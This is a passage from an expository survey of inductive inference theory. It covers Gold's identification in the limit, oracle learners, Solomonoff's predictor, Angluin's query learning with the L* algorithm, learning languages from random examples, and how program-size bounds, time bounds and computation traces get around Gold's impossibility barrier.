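More data can lengthen the range of inputs on which a guess may be wrong, and that range always includes the next input. For some targets, infinitely many guesses are actually wrong or run forever on the next input. If there were no such targets, running each guess on the next input would eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, which no algorithm can do.

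A guarantee of correctness on all but finitely many inputs is weak in practice, since the exceptions could include every input that anyone will ever try. Kötzing states that, for learners that may keep changing their program, each higher limit on the number of errors makes more classes of functions learnable, so no fixed limit is enough to learn every total computable function.

### Learners with an oracle

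The remaining assumption is that the learner is an algorithm. To study learning without this assumption, computability theorists give the learner an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of one kind, including questions no algorithm can answer. Fortnow and colleagues compare the oracle to a fellow student who knows no more about the target than the learner does but may still help.

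A learner with an oracle for the halting problem can identify every computable function in the limit. Before running a program on an input, the learner uses the oracle to check whether the program will halt there, and skips the program if it won't. No run goes on forever, so identification by enumeration works even on the list of all programs. This procedure goes back to Gold's 1967 article.

Fortnow and colleagues use a learner with a halting oracle to give a second, very short proof of Harrington's theorem. A learner without the oracle guesses a program that, on input x, imitates the learner with the oracle. Whenever the imitated learner would query the oracle about whether a program halts, the guessed program runs that program for x steps and uses the answer "no" if it hasn't halted by then. The learner with the oracle makes only finitely many queries on any given data, so all the answers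 are correct once x is large enough.

Learning every total computable function is strictly easier than solving the halting problem, though. Adleman and Blum (1991) proved this in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, where they also showed that the learning problem is exactly as hard as determining in the limit whether a given program halts on every input. The oracles that suffice are those that logicians call "high", which are the oracles that can be used to compute a single function that eventually exceeds every total computable function.

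This description explains why high oracles suffice. The learner for functions with a known form of time limit failed in general because no computable limit covers all total computable functions, but G does. If a program halts on every input, its running time is a total computable function. G(x) is therefore larger than the running time for all but finitely many x, and adding a constant C covers the exceptions. The learner can use C + G(x) as its time limit and raise C whenever no program passes. Adleman and Blum also proved the converse, that an oracle that isn't high is never enough.

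Fortnow and colleagues prove that no oracle is enough if the learner can ask at most a fixed number m of questions. The m yes-or-no answers have only 2ᵐ possible combinations, so a team of 2ᵐ ordinary learners, each assuming a different combination, could do the same job without the oracle. But no finite team can identify every total computable function.

If the learner may ask the oracle only finitely many questions, with no fixed limit on the number, the halting oracle is no longer enough, because the learner needs it to check its guess against each new example. An oracle that determines whether a program halts on every input would be enough. The learner asks about each program once, before considering it, and stops asking when it reaches a correct one.

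Weaker oracles can suffice for behaviourally correct learning, in which the learner may keep changing between correct programs. Fortnow and colleagues construct one that is "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs with access to it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. No low oracle is high, so this one isn't enough for a learner that must settle on one program. They left open exactly which oracles suffice for behaviourally correct learning.

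### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, from the 1960s, also succeeds by giving up computability. It considers all programs at once and gives shorter ones more weight. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). The weights add up to at most 1 because the method uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Solomonoff's predictor outputs probabilities. A simplified version for sequences of 0s and 1s, which is easier to analyse, keeps the programs that have produced all the values so far, adds up the weights of those that output 0 next and those that output 1 next, and predicts the value with the larger total.

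Suppose a program of length ℓ computes the target sequence. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, just as each error in the majority method of Barzdin and Freivalds eliminates at least half of the remaining programs. The remaining weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−ℓ), because the target program is never eliminated. The predictor therefore makes at most ℓ errors. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence continues.

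Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, because finding the programs that have produced all the values so far requires determining which programs halt. Another proof is that the predictor eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, which no algorithm can do. Giving each program a time limit would make the predictor computable, but it would then be wrong at every step on the computable sequence in which each value is the opposite of its prediction.

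## Angluin's 1988 model of exact learning by asking questions

A learner in Gold's model usually can't tell whether its current guess is the final one. Zeugmann (2005), in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning*, warns that this uncertainty may be prohibitive in many applications. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a model that avoids it. The learner asks questions of a teacher who knows the target, and must eventually stop and give a single, exactly correct answer.

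The target is a subset of a fixed universe, such as the set of all strings, so we can treat it as a function that returns yes or no. The learner has a list of candidate sets that includes the target. In Angluin's introductory example, the universe is the set of all pairs of poker hands with no card in common, and the target is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second.

### Six kinds of question

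A membership query asks whether a particular element belongs to the target. For a function, this means asking for f(x). In the poker example, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no.

In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis and asks whether it equals the target. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, an element that belongs to exactly one of the two sets. Suppose the learner submits "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher could return the twos against the jacks, which fit this description although the twos lose. A queen-high hand against a jack-high hand would also be a counterexample, since it doesn't fit the description although the first hand wins.

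Angluin defines four more queries about a submitted set H.

| Query | Question | Counterexample if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Does H lie entirely inside the target? | an element of H outside the target |
| Superset | Does H contain the whole target? | an element of the target missing from H |
| Disjointness | Do H and the target have nothing in common? | an element of both |
| Exhaustiveness | Do H and the target together cover the universe? | an element of neither |

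The teacher may pick any valid counterexample, and the learner has to succeed whichever one it gets, even an unhelpful one.

### Learning a finite automaton

Angluin's best-known method, the L∗ algorithm, comes from Angluin (1987), *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. The algorithm learns finite automata using membership and equivalence queries. A finite automaton has finitely many states, reads a string one symbol at a time, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in.

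The learner can't observe the states, but it can infer that two strings lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces one string in the target and one outside it. L∗ keeps a table with a row for each string it is examining and a column for each ending it has tried. Strings with different rows lead to different states, and the algorithm provisionally treats strings with equal rows as leading to the same state.

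Suppose the target is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. L∗ starts with the empty string as its only known state and the empty ending as its only column. It queries the empty string and its two extensions, 0 and 1, and receives the answers no, no and yes. The row for 1 matches no known state's row, so 1 becomes a second state, and the algorithm queries its extensions, 10 and 11.

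| String | In the target? | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | this is the first state, which rejects |
| 0 | no | reading 0 in the first state leads back to it |
| 1 | yes | this is a second state, which accepts |
| 10 | yes | reading 0 in the second state leads back to it |
| 11 | no | reading 1 in the second state leads to the first |

Every extension now has the same row as a known state, so the table describes a complete automaton with two states. The learner submits it in an equivalence query, and the teacher answers yes. The algorithm stops after five membership queries and one equivalence query, with an automaton that is correct for strings of every length.

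The same five answers would fit a different target, the strings in which the number of 1s is one more than a multiple of three. L∗ would then submit the same two-state automaton, and the teacher might return 111, which the automaton accepts but which isn't in the target, because three is a multiple of three. The algorithm adds 111 and its beginnings to the table. The empty string and 11 had equal rows until now, but adding a 1 to them gives 1, which is in the target, and 111, which isn't. L∗ therefore adds the ending 1 as a new column. This splits the rejecting strings into two states, and the resulting three-state automaton is correct.

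If the smallest correct automaton has n states, the table has at most n distinct rows, because different rows belong to different states. Each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, so L∗ needs at most n equivalence queries. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) states the theorem with a total running time polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

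*A Verified Implementation of the L∗-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm always terminates and never outputs an automaton with more states than the smallest correct one. Both guarantees hold even if the teacher sometimes misses a counterexample, but the output is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher never accepts a wrong hypothesis.

### When the learner needs exponentially many questions

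Other classes are much harder to learn, even when they are finite. Suppose the target set contains a single string of n binary digits, like a password, and every hypothesis the learner submits must also contain exactly one string. Angluin proves that a learner restricted to membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 1,048,575 when n is 20.

The proof uses a teacher who delays choosing the password. When the learner asks about a string x, the teacher answers as if x were not the password. For an equivalence query about {x}, the teacher answers no and returns x as the counterexample. Each query eliminates at most one string, and the answers are consistent with any remaining string being the password, so the learner can't be sure of the password until only one string remains.

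A superset query would reveal the password immediately, because the only possible counterexample is the password itself. An equivalence query about the empty set would do the same, but it isn't allowed because each hypothesis must contain exactly one string. L∗ doesn't have this restriction. For a password of two or more digits, its first hypothesis is an automaton that rejects everything, so the teacher has to reply with the password. The lower bound therefore depends on which hypotheses the learner may submit as well as on which kinds of query it may use.

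If the learner may submit any set, it can use the majority method of Barzdin and Freivalds to identify the target among N candidates with about log₂ N equivalence queries. In each query, the learner submits the set of elements that more than half of the remaining candidates contain. Angluin points out that keeping an explicit list of the candidates is infeasible in most domains.

For some logical formulas, the learner can use the majority without a list. One example is the class of formulas over n variables that require several clauses to hold at once, where each clause is an "or" of at most k variables or negated variables. The learner starts with the formula that contains all possible clauses, at most (2n + 1)ᵏ of them. Each counterexample makes the target true and the hypothesis false, so the learner deletes every clause that the counterexample makes false. With ten variables and k = 2,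 this takes at most 441 counterexamples.

Angluin proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990) that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn finite automata efficiently. Membership queries alone are not enough either, since an automaton with n + 2 states can accept only a single n-digit password, and a learner may have to try almost every possible password to find it. L∗ is efficient because it uses both kinds of query.

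### Replacing equivalence queries with random tests

A human expert can usually answer membership queries but may be unable to check a whole hypothesis. Angluin therefore shows how to replace each equivalence query with random tests. The learner draws examples from a probability distribution and compares them with its hypothesis. It uses an example that disagrees as the counterexample, or continues as if the teacher had answered yes if they all agree.

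The learner needs two numbers from PAC learning. The accuracy ε is the largest acceptable probability that the final hypothesis is wrong on a new random example, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of missing this accuracy. In place of its i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

examples, rounded up. A hypothesis that is wrong with probability at least ε passes all these tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ. This is at most e^(−ε·qᵢ), which is at most δ/2ⁱ. Adding up δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on gives at most δ, so the guarantee holds however many queries the learner makes.

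For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 2.996 and ln 2 is about 0.693. The first query therefore takes 100 · 3.689 examples, or 369 after rounding up. Each later query takes about 69 more than the one before. The second takes 439, the tenth takes 993, and the first ten take 6,813 in total.

The result is PAC learning, which does not guarantee that the learner finds the exact target. Suppose the target is the set of strings whose number of 1s is one more than a multiple of three, and that only one random string in ten thousand contains three or more 1s. A two-state automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s classifies all strings with fewer than three 1s correctly, so it passes all 369 tests with a probability of at least 96%. If it passes, the learner stops with an automaton that is right on at least 99.99% of random strings but wrong on infinitely many strings.

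Angluin also shows that the conversion doesn't work efficiently in the other direction, again using the password. A PAC learner draws random strings, each labeled as the password or not. If the password turns up, the learner outputs it. Otherwise it outputs any string that hasn't turned up. That guess is probably wrong, but the error hardly affects accuracy, since strings that never turn up in a large sample are probably rare. For 20 digits and the same ε and δ, Angluin's argument gives a sample of 3,372 strings, compared with more than a million queries for exact learning.

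### A teacher for arbitrary programs

If a class is listable, an equivalence teacher allows identification by enumeration to stop. The learner submits the first program on the list, then the second, and so on, until the teacher answers yes. Without the teacher, the same search reaches a correct program, but the learner is never told that it is correct.

In Angluin's model, a learner for these classes can tell when it has finished, and for some of them it can also learn efficiently. There are about 10⁵⁸ ways to fill in the tables of a 20-state automaton that reads 0s and 1s. Identification by enumeration might have to reject an enormous number of them, while L∗ needs at most 20 equivalence queries. Gold's model covers much broader classes, such as all primitive recursive functions, but guarantees only that the learner will eventually succeed.

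An equivalence teacher for arbitrary programs would remove Gold's barrier at once. The learner could ask whether program 1 computes the target, then program 2, program 3 and so on. Every total computable function has a program somewhere on the list of all programs, so the teacher would answer yes after finitely many questions. The learner would need no examples and would know that it had finished. (Membership queries can't achieve this, since choosing inputs doesn't enlarge the learnable classes in Gold's setting.)

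No algorithm can answer every equivalence query correctly, as this teacher must, even when the target is the function that always outputs 0. Given any program p and input x, we can write a program q that, on input n, runs p on x for n steps, then outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. The program q always halts, and it computes the target if and only if p never halts on x. An algorithm that could answer the equivalence query about q for every p and x would therefore solve the halting problem.

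We can also write a program that, on input n, runs p on n and outputs 0 if p halts. This program computes the target exactly when p halts on every input, so the teacher would also have to decide whether p halts on every input. That makes the teacher as powerful as an oracle for this question, and such an oracle lets a learner identify every total computable function after finitely many questions.

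An algorithm that has a program for the target can still do part of the teacher's job. It can compare the submitted program with the target on more and more inputs and will eventually find a wrong value if there is one. But it can't always confirm that the submitted program is correct, or detect that it runs forever on some input. The ordinary stream of examples would also eventually reveal any wrong value the algorithm finds.

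This difficulty does not arise for finite automata, because an algorithm can compare any two of them completely. It runs both on the same strings and records which pairs of states they reach together. An automaton with two states and one with three can reach at most six such pairs, so the comparison soon ends. If a pair contains an accepting and a rejecting state, any string that leads to that pair is a counterexample. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* describes an algorithm that acts as both learner and teacher for certain languages that come from logical formulas.

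### Random examples of languages

Angluin also wrote a 1988 technical report, "Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples", about learners that only receive data. The examples come at random, whereas in Gold's model an adversary may choose their order. The results concern languages learned from texts, so every example is a correct sentence, and every correct sentence has a positive probability of appearing. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, credit Angluin with the first study of this setting.

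In 1980 Angluin had already found the condition that separates learnable from unlearnable classes when an adversary orders the text. Each language L in the class needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of sentences from L that are not all in any smaller language of the class contained in L. The class made up of {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with the language of all strings of a's, fails this condition. The infinite language has no tell-tale because any finite set of its strings is also contained in one of the finite languages.

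If a class contains a language without a tell-tale, drawing examples at random doesn't make it learnable when the learner knows nothing about the distribution. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) restate Angluin's result in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. For every learner, such a class contains some language, with some distribution over its sentences, on which the learner fails with probability at least 1/3.

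We can see why for the strings of a's by making longer strings extremely rare. Suppose a learner identified every language in the class with probability above 2/3. We make "aa" so rare that the learner probably guesses {a} before "aa" first appears. We then make "aaa" so rare that the learner probably guesses {a, aa} before "aaa" first appears, and so on. These choices give a distribution over all strings of a's. At each of infinitely many points in the stream, the learner guesses a finite language with probability close to 2/3 or higher, so it can't settle on the infinite language with probability above 2/3, which contradicts our assumption.

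If the learner knows something about the probabilities, a missing sentence can count as evidence that a guess is too large, which an ordinary text can never provide. Suppose the learner knows that "aaa" would have a probability of at least 1/1,000 if the target were the infinite language. The chance of "aaa" being missing from 10,000 random examples would then be at most about 1 in 22,000, so if it is missing, the infinite language is very unlikely to be the target.

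Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, turned this idea into a general method. It applies to any family of languages for which an algorithm can list membership programs that always halt. The learner must also be able to compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. It then identifies the target with probability one. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, draws the same contrast. Far more is learnable than in Gold's model when the random model is fixed, but only about as much as in Gold's model when the learner must succeed under every random model.

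Zeugmann describes "stochastic finite learning", in which a learner with some knowledge of the distribution halts after finitely many random examples with a hypothesis that is exactly right with high probability. This works for the pattern languages, such as the set of all strings of the form w1w, where w is any non-empty string. The full class of pattern languages is not PAC-learnable.

### Why random order adds nothing for functions

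Input-output examples rule out wrong values, so a learner doesn't have to infer anything from what is missing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if every input has a positive probability, a random stream contains every input with probability one. A learner that succeeds in Gold's sense on every permitted stream therefore also succeeds on a random stream with probability one.

Presenting examples in random order doesn't make any additional class of functions learnable with probability one, provided that the inputs come from a fixed distribution that an algorithm can sample. A learner with ordinary data could create the random order itself by drawing inputs at random and waiting for each one's input-output pair to appear. It would then be a randomized learner with the same chance of success. By Pitt's theorem on randomized learners, no such learner can identify every total computable function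 with any fixed positive probability. The distribution must be fixed because one that varied with the target function could encode a program for that function.

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify every countable collection of languages from random examples labelled as correct or incorrect. This is consistent with Gold's theorem, even though there are only countably many total computable yes-or-no functions, because their learner can check whether any given string belongs to any given language in the collection. No algorithm could make these checks for a list of all total computable yes-or-no functions.

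## Proofs that information about the computation removes the barrier

Gold's theorem assumes that an example consists of an input and the function's value there. An ordinary algorithm that also receives even a little information about the size or running time of a program for the target can identify every total computable function in the limit, settling on one program that is correct on every input.

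### A bound on the size of the program

In a 1979 article, Rūsiņš Freivalds and Rolf Wiehagen first studied learners that know an upper bound on the size of some program for the target. If the bound is 1,000 bits, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. Because the list is finite, the learner can use the method from Zeugmann and Zilles's survey that worked when the first input was a bound on the program's number. It discards each candidate once it finds an error in its output, and guesses a program that runs all the others in parallel and returns the first answer.

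Suppose that the target is 2ˣ and the bound leaves four candidates.

| Candidate | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Value at 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | discarded at x = 2 |
| search for n with n × n = x | 0 | 1 | runs forever | discarded at x = 0 |
| 2ˣ | 1 | 2 | 4 | stays |
| a program that never halts | none | none | none | stays |

After three examples, the guess runs the last two candidates in parallel and always gets its answer from 2ˣ.

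Gold's construction fails against this learner at its first step, which requires the learner to identify the function "σ followed by 0s" for longer and longer lists σ. Only finitely many functions have a program within the bound, so the learner doesn't have to identify most of these functions.

The final guess contains several programs and may be larger than the bound. To produce a single program within the bound, the learner would have to choose among the remaining candidates, and would again face the problem of whether to wait for a slow program or switch to another. *Learning small programs with additional information*, by Freivalds, Smith and colleagues, reports that a learner can always settle on a program no larger than the bound in some programming languages but not in others. It also reports that a size bound makes every total computable function learnable by "co-learning", in which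 the learner makes no guesses and instead eliminates programs from the list until only one, a correct one, remains.

Any upper bound on the program's length will do, so the hint can be much shorter than the program. A helper could send the learner a number m, which they have agreed means that the program has at most 2ᵐ bits. Sending m = 10 takes four binary digits and covers programs of up to 1,024 bits, and sending m = 50 takes six and covers programs of up to about 140 terabytes.

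Still, no fixed number of digits is enough for all targets. Otherwise a finite team of ordinary learners, one for each possible hint, would identify every total computable function, which no finite team can do. Freivalds and Zeugmann prove upper and lower bounds on how much outside help different types of learning need in a technical report from Hokkaido University. Jain and Sharma (1993), in *Learning with the knowledge of an upper bound on program size*, extended the idea to identifying languages from texts.

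### A rough running time with each example

Papazov and Flammarion add information to every example instead of giving one hint at the start. A time-bound observation is a triple (x, f(x), t), where t is a rough upper bound on the number of steps taken to compute f(x). There must be a single program for f that finishes within the stated time on every input shown.

For example, let f(x) be the square root of x, rounded down. One candidate is a program that searches for an n with n × n = x and so halts only on perfect squares. Another searches for the largest n with n × n ≤ x. On the observation (49, 7, 500), both candidates produce 7 within 500 steps. On (50, 7, 500), the second candidate produces 7, but the first is still running after 500 steps, so the learner rejects it. Given only the pair (50, 7), the learner couldn't have known whether to keep running the first candidate.

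The general proof uses identification by enumeration on the list of all programs. A program passes an observation if it outputs f(x) within t steps, so every check ends. The program whose steps the bounds limit passes every observation, so the learner's guess eventually stops changing, as it does on a list of programs that always halt.

This method doesn't need a time limit in advance, unlike the method for functions with a known form of time limit, because the examples supply one for the particular target. The limit can be loose. Even if every t were a million times too large, the learner would still settle on a correct program, though it would do more work on each check.

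We can run Gold's construction against this learner, attaching to each value a bound of, say, ten steps per digit of the input. As with the learner for polynomial-time functions, this produces a total computable function g on which the learner changes its guess forever. But the learner succeeds whenever the bounds are correct, so no Turing machine can compute g within ten steps per digit. These bounds are therefore false, and the theorem doesn't apply to this stream.

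The result also depends on what counts as a step. A two-tape machine can check in about 3n steps whether a string of length n is a palindrome, by copying the string to the second tape and comparing the two copies in opposite directions. A one-tape machine has to carry symbols back and forth, which takes a number of steps proportional to n². A learner that tested one-tape machines against the two-tape machine's step counts would eventually reject every correct one.

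For this reason, Papazov and Flammarion assume in their general result (Theorem 14) that machines can simulate one another with bounded overhead. For example, a Turing machine might be able to simulate t steps of another device in at most c · tᶜ steps, for some constant c unknown to the learner. The learner can then reuse the counter C from its method for polynomial time, with a limit of C · t^C steps. A one-tape machine can simulate t steps of a two-tape machine in time proportional to t², so the learner would soon allow enough steps in the reversed-strings example.

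Bounded overhead is a claim about physical devices, so mathematics alone can't prove it. Papazov and Flammarion don't need this assumption if the observed step counts come from a Turing machine (Corollary 15), because that machine is then one of the candidates.

Like their theorem about known time limits, this one covers partial computable functions, and the examples come only from inputs on which the function has a value.

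### Traces with hidden states

A trace contains much more than a step count. Papazov and colleagues define it for a machine that works on an unlimited grid of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. A Turing machine is the special case that stays in one row. The machine has finitely many internal states, and what it writes and where it moves depend on its current state and the symbol it has read. The learner sees a (read, write, move) triple for every step but never the state.

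A two-state machine that computes parity is a small example. It outputs 1 if a string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The machine reads the string from left to right, erases each bit, and uses its state to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. When it reaches the blank cell after the string, it writes the answer and stops. On the input 1011, it takes five steps.

| Step | Read | Write | Move | State before the step (hidden) |
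|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | blank | right | even |
| 2 | 0 | blank | right | odd |
| 3 | 1 | blank | right | odd |
| 4 | 1 | blank | right | even |
| 5 | blank | 1 | stop | odd |

The trace consists of the triples (1, blank, right), (0, blank, right), (1, blank, right), (1, blank, right) and (blank, 1, stop). A machine with a single state could have produced it by erasing every bit and always writing 1 at the end.

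The input 11 gives a second trace: (1, blank, right), (1, blank, right), (blank, 0, stop). Here the machine read a blank and wrote 0, whereas in the first trace it read a blank and wrote 1. A machine with one state always responds to the same symbol in the same way, so the learner has proved, without observing any states, that this machine has at least two, not counting a halting state.

The two traces don't determine the machine, because they also fit a two-state machine that ignores the 1s and outputs 1 if the string contains a 0, as 1011 does and 11 doesn't. A third trace, for the input 0, rules out this machine because the trace ends in 0 and the machine would write 1. If we allow the symbols 0, 1 and blank and the moves left, right and stop, there are 15⁶ = 11,390,625 possible tables for a machine with two working states. Going through the cases shows that only the parity machine's table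 fits all three traces.

Larger machines may still fit the traces. For example, a four-state machine that outputs 1 if the string contains at least three 1s agrees with all three. A learner that tries machines in order of size will guess the parity machine first. If the target were the larger machine, the input 1 would produce a trace ending in 0 instead of 1, and the learner would reject the parity machine and try the next one.

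### Why enumeration works on traces

The hidden part of the machine is a finite-state transducer. For each symbol the machine reads, the transducer emits a symbol to write and a move. Each trace is therefore an input-output example for the transducer, with the sequence of reads as the input and the sequence of writes and moves as the output. Papazov and Flammarion use this reduction to prove that a learner can identify any computable function in the limit from traces (Theorem 16).

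A finite-state transducer always produces an output, because it looks each one up in a finite table. Checking a candidate against a trace of 1,000 steps therefore takes 1,000 lookups. The tape or grid is the unlimited part of the computation, but the learner doesn't have to recreate it, since the trace already contains every symbol that the machine read. An algorithm can also list all the transducers for a given set of symbols and moves, in order of their number of states. Identification by enumeration on this list reaches a transducer that agrees with every trace.

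That transducer's table may differ from the hidden one's on sequences of symbols that the machine never reads on any of the relevant inputs, but it computes the same function on those inputs. On each such input, the guessed machine and the hidden one start on the same grid and read the same first symbol. The guess agrees with the trace, so it writes the same symbol and makes the same move. Both machines then have the same grid and position, so they read the same second symbol, and this continues until they both stop with the same answer.

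A wrong transducer may control a machine that runs forever on some input, but the learner doesn't have to wait to detect this. If the real machine stops on that input after 200 steps, the wrong candidate must differ from the trace within those 200 steps, and the learner finds the difference there.

Traces also set a stricter standard than answers do, because the learner has to reproduce the visible procedure as well as its result. Another machine could compute parity by moving to the right end of the string first and erasing the bits on its way back. It would give the right answer for every string, but the learner would reject it at the first step because the machine leaves the first bit in place.

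### Biermann's sample computations

The problem of reconstructing a machine from its steps is much older than Papazov and Flammarion's theorem. Biermann (1972) studied it in *On the inference of Turing machines from sample computations*, five years after Gold's article on identification in the limit. Given records of a Turing machine's steps on some inputs, the task is to find a controller that would have taken the same steps.

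We can treat this as a labelling problem. We attach a state label to every step of every trace, and start each trace with the same label. Two steps that have the same label and read the same symbol must write the same symbol, move the same way and lead to the same next label. We then look for a labelling with as few labels as possible. In the parity example, the last steps of the first two traces both read a blank but write different symbols, so they need different labels. We can work backwards from this conflict to the earlier steps that must have led to different states. Papazov and Flammarion put observations of this kind into Gold's framework, where the question is whether the learner's guesses eventually become correct for every target.

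### Traces and annotations for languages

Traces also help with Gold's other impossibility theorem, in which the learner receives only correct sentences of a language and so can't correct a guess that includes too many sentences. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) give the learner each correct sentence together with a record of how some fixed machine accepts it. Perfect traces make every language that a Turing machine can recognise identifiable in the limit, which is impossible without traces even for the class of languages that finite automata recognise.

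Their traces show more than Papazov and Flammarion's do. For a finite automaton, the learner sees the sequence of states, and for a Turing machine it also sees the whole tape and the position of the head. A very simple learner can therefore collect every rule it has seen the machine use and guess the machine that has exactly these rules. The guess never accepts a sentence that the real machine rejects, because it uses only the real machine's rules. The real machine has finitely many rules, so after finitely many examples the learner will have seen all the rules needed to accept the correct sentences.

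The labels don't have to be machine states. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, label each beginning of a sentence, including the empty one, with a number. This is the number of different letters that can come right after it in a correct sentence, plus one if the beginning is already a correct sentence. An alphabet of k letters requires at most k + 1 different labels. For languages that contain only strings of a's, the labels are 1 and 2.

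| Language | Numbers for "a" | Numbers for "aa" |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1, 1 | not in the language |
| {a, aa} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| {a, aa, aaa} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| all non-empty strings of a's | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Without the numbers, no learner can identify all the finite languages of this kind together with the infinite one. A learner that receives the numbers can guess the infinite language until it sees a sentence whose last number is 1. That sentence is the longest in the language because no letter can follow it.

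In general, suppose the target L lies inside a larger language that the learner has guessed. The numbers for L are never higher than those for the larger language, and Charikar and colleagues prove that at least one is lower on some sentence of L. Take a string z that belongs only to the larger language. If z is the beginning of a sentence of L, its number is lower for L because z isn't itself a sentence of L. Otherwise, take the longest beginning of z that also begins a sentence of L. The next letter of z can follow there in the larger language but not in L, so the number at that point is lower for L. In both cases, the learner eventually sees a sentence of L whose numbers differ from those for the larger language.

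Annotations designed with the target in mind can give away the answer, just as a helpful order of examples can. For a list of infinite languages, two colours are enough. If the target is the i-th language on the list, we could colour the first i prefixes of every sentence red and all later ones blue. Any sufficiently long sentence would then reveal i. The numbers that Charikar and colleagues use avoid this problem because they depend only on the language, not on its place in a list.

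*Globally Consistent Coloring* (2026) proves a limit on how far such annotations can shrink. If each sentence carries only one label, and a single explicit rule assigns the labels for all languages, then no finite set of labels is enough for every countable collection of languages. ("Explicit" here means that the rule is a Borel map, a condition that natural constructions satisfy.)

These annotations solve the problem of guesses that are too large, but not the problem of programs that might never halt. The learner of Charikar and colleagues must be able to check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, and no algorithm can do this when the list contains every language that an always-halting program can decide. The traces used by Peng and colleagues and by Papazov and Flammarion solve both problems because they come from computations that have halted.

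### Conditions on the traces

Identification from traces requires that the traces contain no errors. If someone mistakenly wrote 0 in the last triple of the first parity trace, the parity machine would fail that check, and the learner would discard it for good. Peng and colleagues study learners that receive incomplete traces with errors chosen by an adversary, and find that the amount of error a learner can tolerate depends on the type of machine.

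Charikar and colleagues show how a learner can tolerate up to ℓ wrong labels in each annotation. If the correct annotations of a sentence in two languages differ in at most 2ℓ places, errors can make them identical, so the learner needs a sentence on which they differ in more than 2ℓ places. Charikar and colleagues ensure that there is one, for languages with at least one sentence of length 2ℓ or more, by using more labels. For a two-letter alphabet, their construction uses 3 labels if there are no errors and 64 if each annotation may contain one error.

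The machine must also be deterministic. Suppose a person adding two numbers sometimes writes the carry before the digit and sometimes after it. Two traces of the same sum would differ although nothing visible has changed, and no deterministic transducer could fit both.

The learner has to know what kind of machine it is observing, and the trace has to include everything outside the machine's finite set of states. For example, someone could go through a string, erase each bit and write 1 at the end if the string had as many 0s as 1s. If they keep count in their head, their hidden memory has no fixed limit, because the count can grow with the string. No finite-state transducer can keep such a count, so a longer string would eventually contradict any guess. If they keep the count on a visible part of the tape, the task becomes learnable.

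Finally, every relevant input must eventually appear. If all the additions shown are like 12 + 34, where no column adds up to more than 9, the learner never sees a carry. Its guess will be right on sums without carries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the others. Like Gold's criterion, the theorem doesn't limit how long the learner can take to reach a correct answer. Papazov and Flammarion prove separately that small characteristic sets, finite sets of examples that determine a correct answer, don't always exist for traces.

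### Whether the intermediate steps are needed

Papazov and colleagues motivate training on traces by pointing out, correctly, that traces avoid Gold's barrier and input-output examples don't. This doesn't show that a learner needs to see the intermediate steps.

We can test this by deleting most of a trace. The parity trace for 1011 has five triples, or fifteen entries. If we keep only the input, the answer and the number of steps, we get the time-bound observation (1011, 1, 5). A learner can still identify every total computable function from such observations. Adding the length of the trace to each input and answer is therefore enough to remove Gold's barrier, and a much less precise number would work equally well.

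With a bound on the program's size, the learner doesn't even need a number for each example. Such a bound is easy to find for functions that people actually compute, because any program that runs on a real computer has to fit in the computer's memory. For example, we could safely assume that some program of at most 140 terabytes performs addition, although the learner may then have more than 2^(10¹⁵) candidates to go through.

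The content of the steps can still help the learner locate errors. A learner with time-bound observations runs a candidate until it answers or exceeds the limit, and finds out only whether the answer was right. With the parity trace, the first triple alone eliminates 13 of every 15 two-state machines, because it shows what the machine writes and how it moves when it reads a 1 in its starting state. Traces also let the learner build a controller by labelling the steps, without testing complete machines one after another.

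Papazov and colleagues also argue that traces are a realistic kind of data, similar to what children see when they watch adults carry out a task without access to the adults' thoughts. Neural Programmer-Interpreters, earlier neural networks that provably learned decimal addition, needed stronger supervision, with annotations for when each subroutine started and ended.

The learner in the theorem is still impractical. Papazov and colleagues note that enumeration takes time and memory exponential in the size of the target machine. With the three symbols and three moves of the parity example, there are about 11 million two-state machines but 794 billion three-state machines. One of the machines whose traces they use for training has 15 states and nine symbols, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ controllers of that size. The case for showing a learner the intermediate steps therefore depends on how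 much they reduce the number of examples and the amount of computation, and on whether neural networks can use them.

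## Proofs about how many examples exactness takes

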